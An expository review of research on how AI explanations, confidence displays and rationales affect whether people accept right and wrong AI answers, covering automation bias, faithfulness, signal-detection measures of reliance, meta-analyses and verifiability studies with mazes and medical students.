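# Designing AI explanations so that people trust right answers and catch wrong ones

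## Trust, reliance and the kinds of explanation AI systems give

AI systems that answer questions or recommend decisions often include a paragraph of reasons, a list of the factors that most influenced the answer, or a percentage for how likely it is to be right. Researchers call these explanations, and one of their purposes is to help the reader decide whether to accept the answer. The study of how to design them draws on older research into automation in cockpits and factories, on explainable AI (the part of computer science that tries to make models' workings understandable to people), and on the psychology of how people respond to reasons. A recurring difficulty is that an explanation can make an answer easier to accept without helping the reader notice when it is wrong.

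Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed AI responses to 308 American adults. One response said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. It explained that Brazil is the largest and most populous country on the continent, and that it has over 213 million people out of around 430 million, "a significant majority". The answer is wrong, and the explanation contradicts it, since 213 million is about half of 430 million. Three of the twelve wrong answers in the set came with explanations that contradicted themselves in this way, and people who saw one of the three still went along with it about 70% of the time. The study used questions that most people get wrong unaided, so participants were already inclined towards the wrong answers.

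### Trust and reliance

Reliance is whether a person accepts, changes or rejects an AI's answer. Trust is the attitude behind that behaviour. People use the words interchangeably, and design guidance doesn't always distinguish them either. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guide for product designers, defines trust as a willingness to take a risk in the expectation of a benefit, which falls between an attitude and an action.

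In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review whose definition of trust researchers still quote, Lee and See separated trust from reliance more firmly. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because they are even less sure of their own skill.

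Overreliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The distinction comes from a 1997 paper on automation, in which Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each problem. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, putting the benefits of automation at risk.

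With chatbots, overreliance seems more common than underreliance. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, with as many follow-up messages as they liked. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. These numbers are small, and Kim and colleagues offer them only as context.

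Designers want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the chance that the AI is right in each case. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a user gives every answer 80% trust. The user's trust matches the AI's accuracy on average, but the user can't tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See therefore separated three properties of trust. Calibration is the match between trust and a machine's capability, resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

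Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but their other instruments never were. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (commission errors). Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84.

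The students also underestimated the accuracy of the aid's directions, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. Yet they still followed the aid more often than not when the gauges in front of them showed it was wrong. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have given a misleading picture of their reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give attention the central role in such lapses. This fits the students' behavior, since someone who never looks at the gauge sees no reason to doubt the aid.

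### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The officer might see any of the following.

| Kind | What it is | Example for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | A score for how far each input pushed the answer one way or the other | Existing debts −40, income +15, years in current job +5 |
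| Heatmap | Colour over the parts of an image that most influenced the answer | A photo of the applicant's house, with the sagging roof in red |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have changed the answer | "With £4,000 less debt, the recommendation would have been to approve." |
| Rationale | A written explanation, in ordinary sentences, of why the answer is supposed to be right | "The applicant's debts are high for her income, which leaves little room for another monthly payment." |
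| Reasoning trace | The text a model produces while working towards its answer, in full or in summary | "Income 2,400 a month, debts take 1,100. The car loan ends in March, but that is still tight. Refuse." |
| Confidence display | A number, word or graphic for how likely the answer is to be right | "Refuse (78% confident)" |

A confidence display gives no reasons, so it is an explanation only in a loose sense. The table includes it because it is another way to help people decide whether to trust an answer, and because it is the obvious baseline for the others.

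Feature weights, heatmaps and counterfactuals come mostly from explainable AI work that predates chatbots. Rationales are now the form most people see, because large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, seldom give an answer alone. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people prefer longer responses and developers tune the models on people's preferences. A post-hoc explanation is one that a system generates after its answer, to account for it. Most of the kinds in the table can be post-hoc, including feature weights.

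### Convincing, faithful and right

A faithful explanation is an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Fluency is no evidence of faithfulness, as Kim and colleagues' study materials show. For each of twelve questions, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a confident paragraph both times. The population figures cannot have led the model to "yes" on Brazil, because the experimenters had supplied the "yes". When no sources were included, readers rated how well the response justified its answer almost identically for right and wrong answers, at 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, without assuming that the model reached the answer that way.

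MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a system that Upol Ehsan, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleague Mark Riedl built to explain the moves of a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that had learned to play the video game Frogger. The researchers recorded people talking while playing the game, then adapted a translation program to turn the network's moves into sentences a human player might say, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck." Because the sentence comes from how people talk about the game, it would sound just as natural if the network had moved for a different reason.

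*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points to evidence that reasoning traces do not faithfully represent the model's computations. Users often read these traces, which the model produces before its answer, as a record of where the answer came from.

Even a faithful explanation does not necessarily show that the answer is right. Suppose the loan model refused an applicant because of debts of £40,000, and its explanation correctly gives that reason. If a clerk typed one zero too many, the officer has an accurate explanation of a mistaken decision. The officer knows why the model refused the loan, but not whether the applicant would repay it.

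A faithful explanation helps most when its reader has relevant knowledge that the model lacks. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an interpretable medical model that treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts found this suspect and concluded that the model had picked up a spurious correlation. A reader without medical training might well have accepted it. In a 2018 study reported by MIT Technology Review, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research found that transparent models can make it harder for non-experts to detect and correct the model's mistakes, apparently because there is too much to take in.

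### The promise of explainable AI and the first doubts

The neural networks behind most recent progress in AI work well, but even their developers usually cannot trace how a trained network reaches a given answer. Explainable AI grew out of this problem. It hardly matters for film recommendations, but in policing or medical diagnosis people need to know when the answer is wrong. Explanations were supposed to help people follow the AI when its reasons made sense and doubt it when they didn't. Early experiments seemed to support this. People made more accurate decisions when the AI gave explanations, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

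Bansal and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that in nearly all of them the AI was far better at the task than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 74.6%. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise the score, even if they agree blindly. The improvement was real, but it doesn't show that anyone had learned to catch the AI's errors.

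The researchers designed a test in which participants would gain nothing by blindly agreeing with the AI. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants saw its recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words that had contributed to the AI's verdict, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. Each version of each task had around 100 participants.

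On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they scored 88%, a difference well within chance. No form of explanation significantly beat the plain confidence figure on any of the three tasks. At least for the beer reviews and the logic questions, the averages combined two opposing effects, because explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

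Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that gave reasons for the AI's second-choice answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. One likely reason is that people who doubt the AI's answer still have to solve the problem themselves.

This result is narrower than its reputation suggests. The comparison group already saw a confidence figure, so the experiment shows that explanations added little to that figure, not what they would add to an answer shown alone. The book reviews were also an exception, since explaining the AI's verdict raised accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to be wary of it. No software of the time could write usable explanations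 for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong option. This makes the logic questions the task most like using a present-day chatbot.

Later findings have mostly been similar. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with nearly 20,000 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. They excluded conference papers, including Bansal's and Kim's, so their evidence is largely separate. However, they selected studies about automation bias or overreliance, so their sample probably leans towards negative results.

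### Why reasons persuade

One psychological account is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A system that gives reasons seems to know what it is doing, and a busy reader may go by fluency and length without working through the content. Some of Kim's participants described doing roughly this. Twenty-eight wrote that they had departed from the AI's answer when it came without an explanation, and one complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Lee and See had collected similar findings about older technology, in which features with no obvious bearing on accuracy increased trust. People judged websites more credible when they listed a physical address or showed photographs of the organisation, and pilots became more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures.

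This account must be incomplete, because some readers do check. Several of Kim's participants noticed the error in the Brazil paragraph, and one worked out that the true share was closer to 50%.

Another account is the illusion of understanding, in which people think they grasp how something works when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Having to write out step by step how each device works lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it. Applying this to AI takes some extrapolation, but people who read a ready-made explanation may keep the illusion because they never have to try explaining the subject themselves.

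The closest evidence from AI itself comes from a study of professionals. Vaughan, Harmanpreet Kaur of the University of Michigan and their colleagues gave eleven AI practitioners at Microsoft a model trained on American census data from 1994 and two popular tools that chart which inputs a model relies on. According to MIT Technology Review, the charts sometimes helped people notice missing values, but more often people misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some could not describe what the charts showed. They became more willing to deploy the model, even when the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense. In a follow-up survey of about 200 practitioners, many were happy to rely on the charts when deciding whether to deploy a model, while admitting that they did not understand the mathematics behind them. Kaur was most surprised that people who found oddities in the data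 made up stories to explain them.

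## Measuring whether an explanation improves people's judgement

People can be happy to rely on explanations they do not understand, so asking users whether an explanation helps is unreliable. It is better to observe what people do with the AI's answers, especially when those answers are wrong.

### Trust ratings, agreement and accuracy

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a questionnaire about trusting an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. A designer who went by ratings alone might therefore discourage people from checking the evidence.

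Counting how often people agree with the AI measures their behaviour, but not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and two people each accept 80, so both have an agreement rate of 80%. One might have accepted exactly the 80 right answers, while the other accepted all 20 wrong answers and only 60 of the right ones.

The accuracy of people's final decisions would distinguish those two, and it is the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported accuracy. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, even though the experiments were chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate.

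As with the fake hotel reviews, though, accuracy can rise simply because people accept more answers from an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photos and from the specifications. When the two matched, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that a match didn't make the answer more likely to be right. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but they did so by making people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

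### The four possible outcomes

Sorting decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the user accepted its answer gives four outcomes.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| User rejects | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

The most important measures are the share of the AI's right answers that users accept and the share of its wrong answers that they accept. An explanation that improves judgement widens the gap between the two.

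People can accept an AI's answer without relying on it. If a doctor has already settled on pneumonia and the AI then suggests pneumonia, the doctor's acceptance isn't evidence that the AI influenced the diagnosis. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance only for cases where the person and the AI disagree.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. On these tasks, at least, people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and an overall agreement rate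 would have hidden this.

Raees and Papangelis describe two similar measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. About half of the 22 experiments used these measures. Both require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which chatbot users rarely do. For experiments that didn't record a first answer, such as Bansal's, Berger and colleagues had to estimate the switching rates from a separate group who worked without AI.

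### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart, turns the two acceptance rates into two more informative numbers:

d' = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The first formula gives discrimination (d', pronounced "d-prime") and the second gives acceptance bias. The z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, where improvement is harder, so going from 89% to 99% counts for over four times as much as going from 50% to 60%.

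A person's d' is 0 if they accept wrong answers as often as right ones, whatever that rate is. Their c is negative if they lean towards accepting answers and positive if they lean towards rejecting them. The formulas assume that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem, which may not be exactly true.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of readers sees only the answers. Another also sees a fluent paragraph that makes every answer sound better. A third sees the answers and the source of each key fact, which makes some of the mistakes easy to spot.

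| Invented data | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 12 | 72 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Fluent paragraph | 72 | 15 | 77 | 0.61 | −0.98 |
| Sources for key facts | 64 | 7 | 77 | 1.23 | −0.23 |

Without an explanation, readers accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The z values are 0.84 and 0.25, so d' is 0.59 and c is −1.09/2, or about −0.55. The fluent paragraph and the sources both raise the number of correct decisions from 72 to 77. The paragraph hardly changes d'. Its readers make more correct decisions because they accept more answers, right and wrong, and most of the answers are right. The sources double d', and their readers accept only 7 wrong answers, compared with 15 for readers of the paragraph. The paragraph would still look better on a measure of agreement,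 because its readers accept 87 answers in total and readers of the sources accept only 71.

Berger and colleagues show that the best value of c depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, so a strong acceptance bias isn't necessarily a fault. When the two are about equally accurate, it is best to lean neither way, and when the AI is much better, the person should lean towards accepting its advice. In the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate, people would have gained from accepting more. Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets as a whole, people leaned towards rejecting advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted on average 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6.

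Berger and colleagues reanalysed about 50,000 decisions from 16 experimental conditions in which people saw explanations, and found no clear overall pattern in either d' or c. Many of these explanations were highlighted words or heatmaps, so the result may not carry over to written rationales.

Some researchers apply the same formulas to a different question. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Their c measures how readily people say the theme is present, and doesn't directly measure how readily they accept the AI's answer. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between people who had no AI and people who saw its recommendations. But those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. Compared with people who had no AI, their c was 0.19 lower, and 0.34 lower when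 the recommendation came with an explanation. If the task were identifying suspects, this shift would mean more false accusations, and comparing accuracy would not reveal it.

### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured how explanations affect people's decisions when the AI is right and when it is wrong. They recruited 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital and gave each one 15 exam-style cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The researchers call these decisions diagnoses, though the task was to choose the right drug from five.

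Students first divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right about 73% of the time on these questions, and divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the model's explanation. On similar questions without AI, the students had averaged about 62%.

"Accuracy" here means the share of points that a student put on the right drug. A student who moves from 60 points to 95 becomes more accurate, even though they would prescribe the same drug. When the model was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Averaged over all cases, the effect is

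0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by the same team, gives different effect sizes in its abstract and introduction, with a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The introduction puts the average gain at 3.2 points, but those two figures would make it about 1.9. The later version's figures are probably better to use, since they follow from accuracy percentages that appear in both versions. A statistical model that allows for differences between students gives similar results, with a gain of 6.0 points and a loss of 4.4.

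Almost all of the effect came from cases where the student and the model disagreed. When the student's first choice was wrong and the model was right, explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the student was right and the model was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. According to the earlier draft, these students had put about 80% on the right drug before they saw any advice, so the recommendation alone caused most of the harm and the explanation added to it. They were far less stubborn than the people in Berger's datasets, perhaps because they knew the model was right more than 70% of the time.

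Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the model was wrong than when it was right. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a student who already agrees with the model has little to revise, and students presumably agreed with it more often when it was right. Calculating d' only for cases where the student initially disagreed with the model would have been a cleaner test.

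Some students saw the model's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. The researchers expected this to make students more cautious, but explanations of wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. The 3.5-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the percentages helped.

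### Weighing mistakes by their cost

An average gain of 3.3 points gives equal weight to rescued decisions, which the explanation turns from wrong to right, and spoiled ones, which it turns from right to wrong. If a spoiled decision does k times as much harm as a rescued one does good, the average gain is 4.6 − 1.3k. The explanations then do more harm than good when k is above about 3.5.

This threshold is rough because Khanna and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points. Even if the gain is taken as exact, the threshold could be anywhere between about 2 and 9. It also depends on the model. If an AI were right 95% of the time and its explanations had the same effects, a spoiled decision would have to do about 24 times as much harm as a rescued one did good. But the effects might change, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

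One reason a spoiled decision does more harm is that explanations made students more certain even when the model was wrong. On the researchers' measure of certainty, which runs from 0.2 for points spread evenly across the drugs to 1 for all points on one drug, the average rose from 0.84 to 0.89. A doctor who feels sure of the wrong drug is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, so the mistake may go uncorrected for longer.

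Guo and colleagues build costs into the measure from the start, by scoring each decision according to its payoff. They compare a real person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always follows the one with the better expected payoff. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's average payoff and B the real person's. Now let the ideal decision-maker follow the AI only as often as the real person does, but on the best possible occasions, and call that payoff Rm. Then

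reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

where Δ is the amount by which R beats always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong occasions. They correspond roughly to acceptance bias and discrimination.

On this view, accepting a wrong answer is not always a mistake in judgement. If the AI had a 90% chance of being right and the person a 60% chance, accepting the AI's answer was sensible, even if it turned out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues would therefore say someone overrelies only if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Their definition is fairer to users, but applying it means estimating how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, while the simpler definition needs only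 an answer key.

### Choosing a measure

The cost-weighted gain is the most useful figure for deciding whether to put an explanation into a particular product, because it accounts for both the AI's accuracy and the stakes, but it must be recalculated when the model or the task changes. For comparing two explanations as aids to judgement, d' is better, since accepting every answer doesn't raise it. The acceptance rate for wrong answers matters most where one accepted mistake could be disastrous, but it should be reported with the rate for right answers, because someone who rejects everything scores perfectly on it. Trust ratings can still help predict whether people will want to use a tool.

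When there are more than two options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. A doctor who turns down the wrong drug, for example, may have four others to choose from. Error recovery counts only the cases in which the person rejects the AI's wrong answer and gives the right one. It is broader than relative self-reliance because it includes people who start out wrong, see a different wrong answer from the AI, and then work out the right one. A good explanation might well cause this by exposing a mistake in reasoning that the reader had also made.

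*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports error recovery separately from agreement with correct predictions. On one task, people shown explanations written by a language model often agreed with the AI when it was right, but they recovered least often when it was wrong. People shown plain probabilities recovered most often. The differences were not statistically significant, and on another task one kind of explanation did best on both measures. Researchers who measure only agreement with correct predictions cannot detect this kind of trade-off.

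All of these measures work only if someone can mark the AI's answer right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for it. A chatbot's summary of a contract may be right about nine clauses and wrong about the tenth, and a reader may accept some of it and rewrite the rest.

A very accurate AI causes a different problem. If it is right 98 times out of 100, a test with 100 questions contains only two mistakes. The acceptance rate for wrong answers can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and at 0% and 100% the z value is infinite, so you can't calculate d' without some adjustment. Accuracy is easy to calculate, but it can be higher for a reader who doesn't check the answers. A reader who accepts everything gets 98 decisions right, while a careful reader who catches one of the two mistakes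 but wrongly rejects five right answers gets 94. If a missed mistake does more than five times as much harm as a rejected right answer, the careful reader does the better job.

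## Deciding when an explanation is worth showing

An explanation takes time to read and can lead people to accept wrong answers, so a designer needs a reason to show one. Its average effect on people's decisions is a weak reason. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments comparing people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw an explanation. Over 11 comparisons, explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations. If people's scores typically differ from the average by ten percentage points, that is a gain of 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is −0.15 to 0.30, so the average effect could well be zero.

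Schemmer and colleagues also compared people who had an AI with explanations to people who had no AI, and found a gain of 0.59 standard deviations. Most of that gain presumably comes from the AI's answers rather than its explanations.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did a similar analysis with three times as many articles. The comparison between explained and unexplained answers covered 7,706 participants, and the extra gain from explanations was again small. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Both analyses provide little evidence about chatbots, because Schemmer and colleagues finished their search in February 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Haag included only feature weights, counterfactuals and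 examples of similar cases.

The effect also varies widely around these averages. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), for example, radiologists who saw explanations were more precise than those who saw only the AI's verdicts, meaning that a larger share of the lung lesions they reported were real. This is encouraging evidence from professionals, although the researchers' preregistered hypotheses didn't cover precision.

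*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people and AI working together with whichever of them was better alone. Across more than 100 experiments, the combination did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a project in which AI agents find new experiments and update the calculation, puts the shortfall at 0.35. The 2024 paper also found that the combination did better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. So if an AI is far better than its users, it makes sense to ask whether they need to decide at all before choosing an explanation to show them.

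### Checking an answer instead of working it out

To explain why the results vary so much, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, ideally with much less effort than solving the problem would take.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through. Without an explanation, you can either take its word for it or solve the maze yourself. If the AI also draws its route, you can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In many problems like this, finding a solution may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one is quick. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match.

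The same kind of explanation can make checking easy on one task and not on another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, a reader who trusts the encyclopaedia can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights the words "the special effects wowed me", the reader has to read to the end of the review to find out that the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

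Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people also showed the gain when given only the AI's answer and a confidence figure.

The pattern may be too neat. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. For instance, they decided that the written arguments Bansal and colleagues supplied with their logic questions did not allow verification, yet a later experiment with the same kind of question found a large benefit from written arguments.

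Some answers can't be verified. For example, nothing in a loan application can show for certain whether the applicant will repay. In such cases, an explanation can at most reveal that the AI relied on a bad reason, such as a mark outside the lung when diagnosing lung cancer. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because an AI is often wrong for reasons that sound sensible, and it is sometimes right even when its reasons seem bad.

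Some explanations also let people check only part of an answer. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, people can see that the route fails, but the maze may still have a way out. If the task is to choose the nearest of three exits, a route to the recommended exit doesn't show that that exit is the nearest, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each one.

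On this account, whether the explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. An AI that guessed the exit and drew the route afterwards would still give the reader a route to check. The AI doesn't have to be very accurate either. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels images correctly 80% of the time, with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations let the person recognise every right answer, and the person labels the other images alone, their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, which is slightly better than working alone even though the AI is usually wrong.

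### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the strongest case that explanations can reduce overreliance. They treat overreliance as a choice people make, perhaps unknowingly, by weighing effort against reward. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort but risks a mistake, while solving the problem alone or checking the AI's explanation takes effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than working alone and when being right matters enough to justify the effort.

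The researchers recruited 731 people online for five studies. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. The explanation was the AI's route, highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people saw the AI's answers with or without the route. On 10 by 10 mazes, the route made no difference to overreliance. The researchers had predicted this, since people can solve a small maze about as easily as they can check a route. They expected an improvement on 25 by 25 mazes but found no clear one. The route reduced overreliance only on 50 by 50 mazes, where it also made people more accurate.

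Another 170 people got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They overrelied more than people who saw the route highlighted and about as much as people who had no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze one word at a time.

The researchers then made the AI's mistakes easier to notice by changing the highlighting colour where the route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but each person saw only three wrong answers, so the result is based on about 45 decisions.

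In one of the other two studies, with 114 people, overreliance was lower when a correct maze earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent. In the last study, 76 people chose between doing mazes with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing them with an explanation for fewer credits. On average, they would give up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People seem to value explanations most when the explanations do the most to reduce overreliance.

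Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that their model also explains Bansal's results. Judging whether a beer review is positive may be so easy that an explanation saves no work, and the arguments for the logic questions may have been as hard to follow as the questions.

The main weakness of the maze studies is that the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible fault, so anyone who checked would find it. A language model can write a rationale for a wrong answer with no fault that its reader could see. Few existing techniques make checking an answer much easier than doing the task. "Maybe we need to build some," Vasconcelos said in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

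Written explanations sometimes have visible faults. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates built on language models. On one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and they correctly said nitrogen. One AI then explained the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another gave a clear explanation for nitrogen, and the players kept their answer.

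Over the tournaments, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so the AIs that cited clues may have been more convincing in other ways. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, but coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question, not quotations, predicted a right answer.

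### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a revision of the study that separated error recovery from agreement. It compared rationales with other kinds of help on two tasks. In the first, a visual puzzle, people chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. In the second, they answered law school admission questions like those in Bansal's experiment.

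In the first of three experiments, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

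People were more confident but no more accurate after seeing the explanations. These figures combine rationales and heatmaps, so they aren't evidence about rationales alone. No group got a third attempt without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having longer to think.

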